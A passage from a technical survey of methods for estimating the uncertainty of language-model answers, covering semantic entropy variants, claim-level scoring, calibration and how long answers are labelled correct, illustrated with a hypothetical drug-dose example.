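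An intermediate rule might merge two answers unless they contradict each other. An answer that gives no dose would then match both 4 mg and 40 mg, which contradict each other, so the score can depend on the order of the samples. Suppose five answers say 4 mg, four say 40 mg and one gives no dose. If the one without a dose comes first, all the others match it and the entropy is zero. If a 4 mg answer comes first, the 40 mg answers form their own group and the entropy is about 0.67. *Semantic Uncertainty* acknowledges that its own groups can depend on order, though Kuhn and his co-authors saw no noticeable problem with short answers. *Intent Factored Generation* avoids the dependence by merging every chain of matching answers, but with the intermediate rule a single answer without a dose would always put the 4 mg and 40 mg answers in one group.

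Farquhar and colleagues recognise that equivalence is harder to apply to passages that express many propositions. In their test on biographies, they split the text into single claims and computed semantic entropy for each.

### Errors of the entailment model

The grouping also depends on the entailment model's accuracy. The usual choice is DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained on pairs of human-written sentences. For *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn and his co-authors checked 300 of its judgements by hand on each of two question sets and found 93% and 95% of them correct. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, its accuracy fell to 61% because many answers were nonsensical strings of words.

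Those checks used short answers, but even in short answers a difference in length can mislead the entailment model. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". The average similarity score was 0.29, where 1 means full equivalence. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn a text into a vector, can instead score contradictory answers as similar. When the researchers changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the encoder still gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91. Both problems are likely to be worse for long answers, which differ more in length and share more of their topic.

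Technical terms add grouping errors that depend on the question. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a system that treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent in answers to a question about what encephalitis inflames. Encephalitis is an inflammation of the brain, so the grouping hid a real disagreement. In another case from their experiments, the system separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" in answers about the launch of a television service. The extra precision hardly mattered, but separating the answers raised the entropy of a correct answer. In medicine, a rule that ignored such differences could also merge "a blood thinner" with "warfarin".

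In the 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5 for one-sentence answers, and its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. A current model should do better and could handle longer texts, which would reduce mistakes like the one about the brain. It would not solve the problem of omitted claims, because even a perfect entailment model would separate the two answers that differ only in whether they mention dizziness.

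Two recent methods try to improve the comparison. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for answers of varying length. It merges identical answers first, then pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.92, and then pairs that the entailment model scores as close enough. Finally, it splits or merges borderline groups where this makes the grouping more coherent. With Llama 3 8B on SquAD questions with their passages, the new grouping raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.614 to 0.730. Across two models and three tasks, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.17. Tong and colleagues also tried asking the question in several paraphrases, which did little by itself and lowered the AUROC in some tests. Their threshold of 0.92 is close to the average of 0.91 that Hoche and colleagues measured for contradictory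 answers, so the method might merge answers that contradict each other, although a different encoder could behave differently.

Hoche and colleagues instead trained an encoder to compare answers in the context of the question. Substituting it for the usual comparison improved existing methods in 120 of 126 tests and raised the best average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76. They trained it on pairs of correct answers as examples of equivalence, and pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer as examples of difference. This assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. The assumption holds for short factual answers, such as the capital of France, but not for paragraphs about a drug, because two correct paragraphs may share only half their claims.

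### Graded similarity instead of groups

Semantic entropy groups equivalent answers together and treats answers in different groups as entirely different, even if they are nearly identical. Several methods replace the groups with degrees of similarity.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, put the similarities between all pairs of answers into a matrix $K$, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one. They then compute the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics, which is the ordinary entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

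$$\mathrm{KLE}(x) = -\mathrm{Tr}(K \log K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

In a simplified case where every pair of ten answers has the same similarity $s$, one eigenvalue is $(1+9s)/10$ and the other nine are $(1-s)/10$. The score is 2.30 when $s = 0$, as for ten separate groups, and zero when $s = 1$. It is 1.68 for $s = 0.5$ and 0.87 for $s = 0.8$, whereas semantic entropy could still give 2.30 for both. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure includes semantic entropy as a special case, in which the matrix has one separate block for each group.

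To build the matrix, they link the answers in a network. In each direction, a link gets a weight of 1 for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and 0 for a contradiction. A function called the heat kernel then spreads similarity through the network, so that two answers with similar neighbours count as more alike. They tested the method on 12 models and the same five question sets as the 2024 semantic entropy paper. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 2 70B Chat.

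| Question set | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| NQ-Open | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy on every dataset. The standard errors are 0.02 to 0.04, so its lead over P(True) was clear only on TriviaQA. P(True) also beat semantic entropy on four of the five datasets, which differs greatly from the averages in the *Nature* paper. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

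The benefit for long answers is less certain. If the entailment model classifies every pair of paragraphs as neutral, every link has the same weight and every question again gets the same score, though a lower one. Similarity can also give too little weight to the claim that matters. Suppose ten answers are identical except for the dose, which is 4 mg in five and 40 mg in the other five. If similarity is the share of claims in common, and is 7/8 between the two groups, the von Neumann entropy is only 0.23. Ten answers that agree on the dose but differ harmlessly elsewhere, with a similarity of 0.8, score 0.87, so they appear much more uncertain than the answers with a tenfold disagreement about the dose. An entailment model that detected the contradiction would prevent this, but it would have to find one conflicting number in two full paragraphs.

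Semantic density repairs a different weakness, which is that semantic entropy scores the question and not the particular answer. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, score a particular answer $y_*$ by how well the sampled answers $y_i$ support it:

$$\mathrm{SD}(y_* \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,k(y_*, y_i)}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad k = P(\text{entailment}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{neutral})$$

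Here $p_i$ is the length-normalised probability of sample $y_i$, and the entailment model supplies the probabilities in $k$. An equivalent sample counts as 1, an unrelated one as ½ and a contradictory one as 0. A higher density means more confidence. With equal weights, in the earlier example of ten answers about the dose, "4 mg" has a density of 0.6, "40 mg" 0.3 and "10 mg" 0.1.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven open models on four sets of short questions, and semantic density had the best AUROC in 26 of 28 cases. Its AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, compared with 0.55 to 0.69 for semantic entropy. Part of the gap arises because the researchers marked each of the ten different answers to a question separately, while semantic entropy gives all ten the same score and so cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is still fair for a patient who wants to know whether one particular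 answer is right. In the other two cases, a simpler score called degree did better. It measures how similar an answer is to the other samples and ignores token probabilities, which were misleading for those models.

Most of these answers were single sentences. If the entailment model classified every pair of paragraphs as neutral, every long answer would have a density of ½. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest splitting long answers into claims.

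In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) let each answer belong partly to several groups, which removes the dependence on order. They use Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable setting that controls how much rare meanings count. They too limit the method to short answers that make a single statement.

### Temperature changes the amount of variation

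How much a model's answers vary depends on the sampling temperature as well as the model's knowledge. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, a temperature of 0.5 worked best, while the 2024 paper used 1. At low temperatures, the samples may all repeat the most likely answer, and at high temperatures, the model may get even a well-known fact wrong.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compared fixed temperatures of 1 and 0.5 with a temperature fitted to a set of questions with known answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B on SQuAD, the discrete version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.590 at temperature 1, 0.653 at 0.5 and 0.707 at the fitted value. On TriviaQA the figures were 0.755, 0.833 and 0.849. Since the model's knowledge was the same in each case, a published AUROC for semantic entropy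 partly reflects the choice of temperature, and a comparison at one fixed setting may underrate the method.

The fitted temperature is a single number for all tokens, so in a long answer it applies both to the choice between two doses and to hundreds of choices about wording and topic. Raising it to expose uncertainty about the dose also makes the paragraphs differ in harmless ways. Lamb and colleagues tested only short answers and left partly correct texts to future work.

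### Errors that every sample repeats

Better grouping and a better temperature cannot help semantic entropy detect an error the model has learned. If the correct dose is 4 mg but the model gives 40 mg in every sample, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if every sample were correct. Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives another answer. Even if it gives the right dose 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten samples all repeat the wrong one.

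Tan and colleagues tested how much this matters for the self-consistent errors they had defined. For four models and two question sets, they compared test sets where every error was self-consistent with test sets where every error varied across samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost directly from how they chose those errors. The samples all agreed, so the errors had the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers varied.

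*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch a consistently wrong model, because it may repeat an answer while giving its tokens low probabilities. This seldom helped much in Tan and colleagues' tests, where a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on varying ones. P(True) did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75. Classifiers that combined the hidden states of the answering model and a second model reached 0.79 to 0.88, even on a question set they had not trained on. These errors can therefore be detected, but this method needs answers marked right or wrong for training and access to both models' hidden states.

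Self-consistent errors may also become a larger share of the total as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.5, so some of the errors they counted as self-consistent would probably have varied at temperature 1.

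Farquhar and colleagues reply that their method targets only confabulations, which they define to exclude systematic errors, and that it does not guarantee factuality. In their blog post, they also exclude cases where a model's training does not carry over to a new setting, and they argue that all these errors need different solutions.

That is a reasonable limit for a method, but a low score only makes a confabulation less likely, and the patient still cannot tell whether the model has learned the wrong dose. The method's usefulness therefore depends largely on how many errors are confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations are a principal category of error because semantic entropy beat embedding regression, which can also detect other kinds. This is weak evidence, since the regression classifier may have been poor. In Tan and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained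 on hidden states from the same question set beat semantic entropy in six of eight comparisons even on varying errors, and in all eight on self-consistent ones. The share of confabulations can also change, because further training can make a model give the same wrong answer every time.

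## Scoring each claim instead of the whole answer

Two sampled paragraphs about a drug seldom mean exactly the same thing, but checking whether other samples support a single claim, such as "the dose is 40 mg", is fairly easy. Many recent estimators for long answers therefore score each claim separately, though this doesn't help catch an error that every sample repeats.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, describe these estimators as a three-stage pipeline. The software splits the answer into either sentences or claims, gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1, and combines these scores into one score for the answer.

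### Splitting the answer

Ordinary software can split a text into sentences, but finding the claims takes a language model. Bouchard and colleagues prompt the model to list one fact per line and to replace pronouns with names. "Adults take 40 mg once a day" should become "Adults take 40 mg of dorvexatine" and "Adults take dorvexatine once a day". Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and three claims were missing from the lists.

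A capable model seldom garbles an answer when it splits it into claims, but how small each claim should be is less clear. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of an athlete who "was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could be one claim or three. It also cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method.

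Small claims can also lose the conditions that made them true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding the overseas departments. A splitter may reduce this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", which is a different claim. In a medical answer, "people with kidney disease take 2 mg" could become "the dose is 2 mg". Other samples that give the usual dose of 4 mg would then seem to contradict it, and the original statement would get a low score even though it was true.

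*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict on the claim. By this test, the kidney disease has to stay in the claim. But if every condition is part of the claim, one wrong year makes the whole claim false. Liu and colleagues keep a core statement and attach each condition to it separately, so a checker can reject the year and accept the population.

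### Four ways to score a claim

Call the sampled answers $y_1$ to $y_m$ and the claim $s$. Let $\eta(a, s)$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how well a text $a$ agrees with the claim. The simplest scorers compare the claim with each full sample and take the average:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta(y_j, s)$$

An entailment model supplies $\eta$ from its probabilities of entailment, $p_e$, and contradiction, $p_c$. Bouchard and colleagues test $p_e$ alone, $1 - p_c$ ("non-contradiction"), and the ratio $p_e/(p_e + p_c)$. The ratio comes from LUQ, a sentence-level estimator published in 2024, and its claim-level version, LUQ-atomic.

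Suppose six of ten samples give the dose as 4 mg, three give 40 mg and one gives no dose. With a perfect entailment model, "40 mg" gets 0.3 from entailment and 0.4 from non-contradiction, because the sample without a dose does not contradict it. A true claim about dizziness that only six samples mention gets 0.6 from entailment and 1 from non-contradiction. When a sample does not mention a claim's subject, the entailment and contradiction probabilities are both tiny. LUQ's ratio divides the first by their sum, so its value is close to arbitrary.

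Entailment models can struggle to find one fact in a full paragraph. Matched-unit scorers avoid this by splitting the samples as well. If $\delta(y_j)$ is the set of units in sample $j$, the scorer uses only the best match from each sample:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{s' \in \delta(y_j)}\eta(s', s)$$

With 25 claims per answer and ten samples, this method takes about 6,250 comparisons instead of 250, so Bouchard and colleagues tested it only on sentences.

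Question-based scorers do not use the other long answers. A language model turns the claim into a question, and the original model answers this question several times. If the new answers are $a_0$ to $a_m$, the score is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta(a_0, a_j)$$

This formula compares the new answers with one another but not with the original claim. If the model wrote "40 mg" in the long answer but replies "4 mg" every time it is asked directly, the formula gives the incorrect "40 mg" claim full confidence.

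Graph-based scorers collect all the distinct claims from all the samples into a set $S$ and draw a network. A line joins a claim to every answer that entails it, and a claim counts as reliable if it is central. One measure, closeness centrality, uses the number of steps $d(s,v)$ from the claim to every other point $v$ in the network:

$$c(s) = \frac{m + 2(|S| - 1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} d(s, v)}$$

The numerator is the smallest possible total distance, with one step to each answer and two to each other claim, so a claim that every answer supports scores 1. An answer that does not support the claim is usually three steps away. With ten answers and 25 distinct claims, a claim that three answers support would typically score 58/72, or 0.81. If every other claim is two steps away, the score depends only on how many answers support the claim, so closeness ranks claims in the same order as the simple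 average. Closeness can improve on that ranking only if some claims are more than two steps apart.

### Semantic entropy for a single claim

Farquhar and colleagues had used the question-based approach in 2024 to apply semantic entropy to paragraphs. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer, in two batches of three.
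3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the paragraph up to that point.
4. For each question, the software groups the three new answers and the original claim by meaning and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
5. The claim's uncertainty is the average over its six questions.

For grouping, two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. If more than half of the answers to a question are refusals such as "unknown", the software assigns the maximum uncertainty.

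Suppose the claim is that adults take 40 mg, and the question is how many milligrams they take. If the model answers 4, 40 and 4, these answers and the original claim form two equal groups, with an entropy of 0.69 out of a maximum of 1.39 (ln 4). Because the original claim is included, three unanimous answers of "4 mg" would also signal a possible error, with an entropy of 0.56 rather than 0. But a badly aimed question has the same effect. If the question is how patients take the drug and the model answers "by mouth" three times, the claim about the dose forms its own group and the entropy is again 0.56. Farquhar and colleagues identify writing well-aimed questions as the main source of errors in the procedure.

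They tested it on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies averaged 442 characters and contained 150 claims in total, 45 of which the researchers marked false by hand. One baseline asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), showed GPT-4 the regenerated answers, asked it ten times whether the claim was true, and took the share of "yes" replies.

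Semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than both baselines. It also gave the highest accuracy on the claims left after dropping the most uncertain ones, until the dropped share reached 20% and P(True) moved slightly ahead. This was encouraging, but the test was small. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of about 0.75 has a standard error of nearly 0.05 even if the claims are independent, and claims from the same biography are not. The procedure also required 20 model calls per claim before any entailment checks.

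### The scorers compared

Bouchard and colleagues compared the four families on two sets of questions. For the first, models had to write biographies of 500 people. They built the second, FactScore-STEM-Geo, from 400 Wikipedia topics: 100 each of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body, and mountains. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the answers: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. For each question, each model wrote one answer to be scored and ten more samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked each one against the Wikipedia article. A typical answer had about five sentences and 25 claims.

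The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models, using each model's best scorer in each family. "Stated confidence" means the model picked a phrase such as "very good chance (80%)" for each unit.

| Unit | Scorer | Biographies | STEM-Geo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Against full samples | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claim | Graph centrality | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claim | Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
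| Claim | New questions | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Sentence | Against full samples | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sentence | New questions | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Sentence | Against best match | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Sentence | Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The simplest method, which compares a claim with the full samples by plain entailment, came within 0.01 of the best score for every model on both question sets. The graph methods scored slightly higher in most cases, but their scores are for the best of five centrality measures, and a developer would not know in advance which one to pick.

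Plain entailment also beat non-contradiction and LUQ's ratio in all ten comparisons. This is surprising given the dizziness example, where entailment penalised a true claim because some samples left it out. Apparently, how often a model mentions something is itself informative. Invented details probably appear in few samples, while the main facts about a person appear in nearly all of them. These AUROCs pool claims from all answers, so part of the signal may also come from distinguishing obscure people from famous ones.

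Estimators had higher AUROCs on claims than on sentences, but the two tasks differ. In the biographies, 65% to 79% of claims were correct but only 35% to 53% of sentences were, since one false claim can make a whole sentence incorrect. The researchers also removed subjective claims, such as praise, but kept all the sentences. The stronger, practical reason to prefer claims is that a flagged sentence may still contain four true statements and one false one.

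The question-based scorers did badly on claims, which seems to contradict Farquhar and colleagues' results. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this to their claims being smaller than the ones Farquhar and colleagues used. From "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a model might write "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so correct answers will differ. A question that allowed only "actor" would have to include the answer. The full sentence, which lists all five professions, is easier to turn into a question. Two other differences between the studies may matter as much. Bouchard and colleagues wrote one question per claim instead of six, and they did not compare the new answers with the original claim.

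Calibration was moderate at best. The researchers measured it with the expected calibration error, which sorts claims into bands by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the share that is correct, so 0 is perfect. Plain entailment had errors of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on STEM-Geo, so a confidence of 0.9 cannot be read as a 90% chance of being right. Some of the graph measures were far worse. PageRank, which measures how often a random walk through the network arrives at a claim, had errors of 0.63 to 0.78. Its scores can rank claims but do not work as probabilities, because they must add up to one over the whole network. Each score is therefore close to zero, and the calibration error nearly equals the share of correct claims.

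The simple method also needs less computation. For an answer with 25 claims and ten samples, it takes about 11 calls to a language model, compared with 31 for the graph methods and 176 for one question per claim with six answers each. Six questions per claim with three answers each, as in Farquhar and colleagues' procedure, would take about 500. Going beyond five samples improved the simple method's AUROC by less than 0.01, so it could use even fewer calls. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by using neutral verdicts from the entailment model to avoid unnecessary splitting, and reports about 60% less running time than with full splitting into claims.

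### When the samples share an invented story

Comparing a claim with other long answers can mislead, because models build on what they have already written. Once a model has written that someone is an architect, it goes on to supply a firm, buildings and awards. If several samples start with the same mistake, their agreement makes it look correct.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) reports a case in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote a biography of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. The model described him as an Irish architect and credited him with a fictitious firm, a landmark tower and two awards. All 11 claims were false, yet three of five samples supported the claim that Byrne was an Irish architect. When asked for Byrne's profession three times in a separate session without the biography, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

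Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ), combines both kinds of evidence. It starts with the share of samples that support a claim. The model then writes up to three questions about the claim and answers each of them three times without seeing the long answer. It also estimates how far these new answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. Contradictions raise the claim's uncertainty. They also raise the uncertainty of later claims, with less effect on more distant ones, on the assumption that an early fabrication makes later claims less reliable. In Farquhar and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, the model sees the preceding text when it answers, so a false premise in that text can influence the new answers.

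Fan and colleagues tested six models on biographies of 50 people and on 50 topics from LongFact, a collection of questions about subjects such as science, history and the arts.

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Share of supporting samples | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Perplexity of the claim | 0.620 | 0.552 |

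The AUROCs are averages over the models, except that the two scores based on token probabilities leave out GPT-4o. The extra questions gave a small gain, and IUQ used about 47% more tokens than the graph method. For GPT-4o on biographies, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.749 for closeness centrality and 0.748 for IUQ.

To test their explanation, Fan and colleagues also compared the new answers with later claims, which cannot have caused the claim being scored. The average AUROC on biographies fell from 0.864 to 0.846, which supports the idea that earlier text matters. But 0.846 is still above the 0.833 for supporting samples alone, so part of the gain comes simply from asking again. This is consistent with the poor results in Bouchard and colleagues' study, because new questions may give a weak score by themselves and still improve a comparison with the samples.

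Both studies found lower scores outside biographies, and the drop is larger than most of the differences between methods. The score for the share of supporting samples fell from 0.83 to 0.72 in one study, and the score for plain entailment fell from 0.77 to 0.69 in the other. The models did not make many more mistakes on STEM-Geo than on biographies, so error rates do not explain the drop. Fan and colleagues note that their biographies are mostly of lesser-known people and that LongFact covers popular topics. FactScore-STEM-Geo also favours well-documented subjects, because its makers chose the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles. A model that knows nothing about an obscure person has to invent details, which vary from sample to sample. Its errors about a chemical element or a nerve may more often be things it has learned wrongly, or small slips in a mostly correct account. If so,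 results on biographies overstate how well claim scores would work on many professional questions.

### Structural entropy

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looks for more information in the network of claims and answers. Its score, semantic structural entropy, is based on the idea that a well-organised network takes fewer bits to describe. The software arranges the network's points into nested groups, choosing the arrangement that takes the fewest bits to describe a random walk through the network.

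A short-answer example shows what the nesting adds. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, one model answers "Ulm, Germany", "Baden-Württemberg, Germany" or just "Germany", which are all correct. Another answers Ulm, Bern or Vienna, which contradict one another. Each model splits its answers in similar proportions, so ordinary semantic entropy is about the same for both, at 1.39 bits for the first and 1.34 for the second. Structural entropy is lower for the first model, at 1.60 bits compared with 2.05, because its answers fit inside one another.

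For long answers, SeSE builds a network of claims and samples and computes the entropy along the path from the top of the hierarchy to each claim. Zhao and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that a claim is in a densely connected part of the network and that many samples support it. They tested the method on 7,407 claims that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash made in biographies and in answers to PopQA, a set of questions about entities with Wikipedia pages. On average, 28% of DeepSeek's claims and 25% of Gemini's were wrong. SeSE had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for discrete semantic entropy adapted to claims and 0.72 to 0.79 for P(True). The confidence that the models stated while writing the answer was nearly useless, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58.

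Semantic entropy was thus a strong baseline here, but claim questions scored by semantic entropy reached only 0.59 to 0.63 on biographies in Bouchard and colleagues' study. SelfCheckGPT, which also checks text against other samples, scored just 0.61 to 0.65 in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Rankings of methods evidently depend heavily on the models and on how each team implements its baselines, including which entailment model it uses to decide whether a long answer supports a claim. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 mini and found that DeBERTa, which Bouchard and colleagues used, did poorly at this task. With ten samples and 25 claims, using GPT-5 mini requires 250 extra calls, though they can run in parallel.

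### Combining the scores

Suppose the dorvexatine answer has seven claims with a confidence of 0.9, and the claim about the dose has 0.4. The mean is 0.84 and the minimum is 0.4. Another answer might have all eight claims at 0.8. Its mean is 0.80, so it ranks below the first answer by mean confidence, although none of its claims stands out as doubtful.

The mean claim score is useful for estimating what share of an answer is likely to be true, for example when comparing two models or choosing between drafts. The minimum claim score is better for deciding whether a pharmacist should check the answer before the patient sees it. But the minimum tends to fall as answers get longer, as the lowest token probability does.

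Multiplying the scores gives the probability that every claim is right, if the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent. Here the product is 0.19, but calibration errors of 0.10 or more per claim make it unreliable as a literal probability. The geometric mean is 0.81, which hides the low score on the dose claim almost as much as the ordinary mean does.

Bouchard and colleagues compared several of these rules by correlating the combined score with the share of correct claims in each answer. The mean did best overall, and using the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This result is partly due to the choice of test, since an average of scores ought to predict an average of labels. The minimum could well have done better in a test of whether the answer contains any error.

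All these rules also depend on how the answer is split into claims. If the splitter turns the dose into two claims, each with a confidence of 0.4, the mean falls from 0.84 to 0.79 even though the answer hasn't changed. A developer who wants dangerous mistakes to count for more has to add weights separately.

Averaging good claim scores did not always produce a good answer score. With plain entailment, the mean claim score had an average correlation of 0.67 with the share of correct claims in biographies, but only 0.27 on STEM-Geo. Semantic entropy over whole answers had correlations of 0.37 and 0.05, as one would expect if long answers seldom match. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that noise in the claim scores accumulates. That cannot be the whole explanation, because non-contradiction was noisier than entailment on single claims but still had a correlation of 0.43 on STEM-Geo. Perhaps entailment,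 unlike non-contradiction, penalises answers on broad topics, where each sample includes different facts.

### Removing the doubtful claims

A developer can also use the scores to edit the answer, by dropping every claim that scores below a threshold and having a language model write a new answer from the rest. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, dropping the less certain half of the claims raised the share of correct ones from 0.72 to about 0.90. The other models and the STEM-Geo questions showed gains of varying size. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains the model itself to state its confidence in each claim as it reasons, then keeps or drops claims based on that confidence.

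The filter also removes true claims. Of 100 claims in those biographies, 72 were true. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were true, so it removed about 23 false claims and 27 true ones. In the dorvexatine answer, a threshold of 0.5 would delete the wrong dose, which is better than leaving it in. But the patient would get a fluent paragraph with no dose, and the mean confidence would rise from 0.84 to 0.9. Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtered answers look more confident and may lead people to trust the remaining errors. Their software therefore also reports the original answer, with the score of every claim.

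The threshold is hard to choose. Bouchard and colleagues report that a threshold tuned on either question set works nearly as well on the other, but their experiment is poor evidence that a hospital could borrow a threshold from another field. They tested Llama 4 using F1, which here combines the share of accepted claims that are correct with the share of correct claims that are accepted. On biographies, plain entailment had an F1 of 0.840 with the threshold tuned on them and 0.812 with the one from STEM-Geo. But 69% of Llama's biography claims were correct, so accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.81. On STEM-Geo, even the threshold tuned there reached only 0.844, and accepting every claim gives about 0.85.

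Filtering also rewards shorter answers. Liu and colleagues point out that a measure based only on the share of correct claims can favour them because they make fewer claims. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) compared model answers with lists of relevant facts from outside sources and found that models are much better at avoiding false claims than at covering the relevant facts. If the dorvexatine answer had left out the pregnancy warning, there would have been no claim about it to score, and the confidence in the other seven claims would have stayed the same.

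Graph methods can help a little, because they collect claims from all the samples and can restore a warning that one answer omitted, but they cannot supply a warning that the model never gives. Finding that omission requires comparing the answer with an outside text, as the methods in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) do. One of them draws questions from source documents and checks whether the documents and the model's answer give the same response to each.

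## Deciding whether a long answer is correct

Every AUROC depends on the labels that mark which answers or claims are wrong. On Vicuna's claims, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.66 with Fadeeva and colleagues' automatic labels and 0.78 on their hand-checked sample. This difference is larger than the difference between claim-conditioned probability and plain sequence probability under either set of labels.

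### Ways of marking an answer

The cheapest method counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a formula from 2004 for grading summaries, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has $\ell$ words, the answer $n_a$ and the reference $n_r$, precision is $\ell/n_a$ and recall is $\ell/n_r$. The usual score combines the two:

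$$F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{n_a + n_r}$$

Suppose the question is "What is the daily dose of dorvexatine?" and the reference is "4 mg once a day". The four-sentence answer with the wrong dose has 37 words, four of which match the reference, so its F1 is 8/42, or 0.19. With the correct dose, it would score 0.24. The short wrong reply "40 mg once a day" scores 0.80. A longer reference doesn't solve the problem. If the reference were the same four sentences with "4" in place of "40", the answer with the wrong dose would score 0.97.

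Embedding methods compare vectors instead of words. SentenceBERT turns each text into one vector and measures the cosine similarity, while BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. These methods can recognise a paraphrase, but Hoche and colleagues found that one wrong number barely changes the similarity. Some studies accept any answer with a similarity above 0.9, so they could accept an answer with a wrong number.

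A model judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt has to define "correct". *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes reference faithfulness from factual correctness. An answer is unfaithful if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It is factually incorrect only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false. For example, if the reference is "4 mg once a day", an accurate paragraph about dorvexatine that also mentions the liver is factually correct but unfaithful.

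Claim-by-claim checking suits long answers better. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split an answer $y$ into a list of short claims $A_y$ and check each one against a source $C$, such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The formula weights every claim equally, however serious the error, and counts missing evidence as an error. One biography stated that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, and annotators marked the claim unsupported because Wikipedia did not mention any donations.

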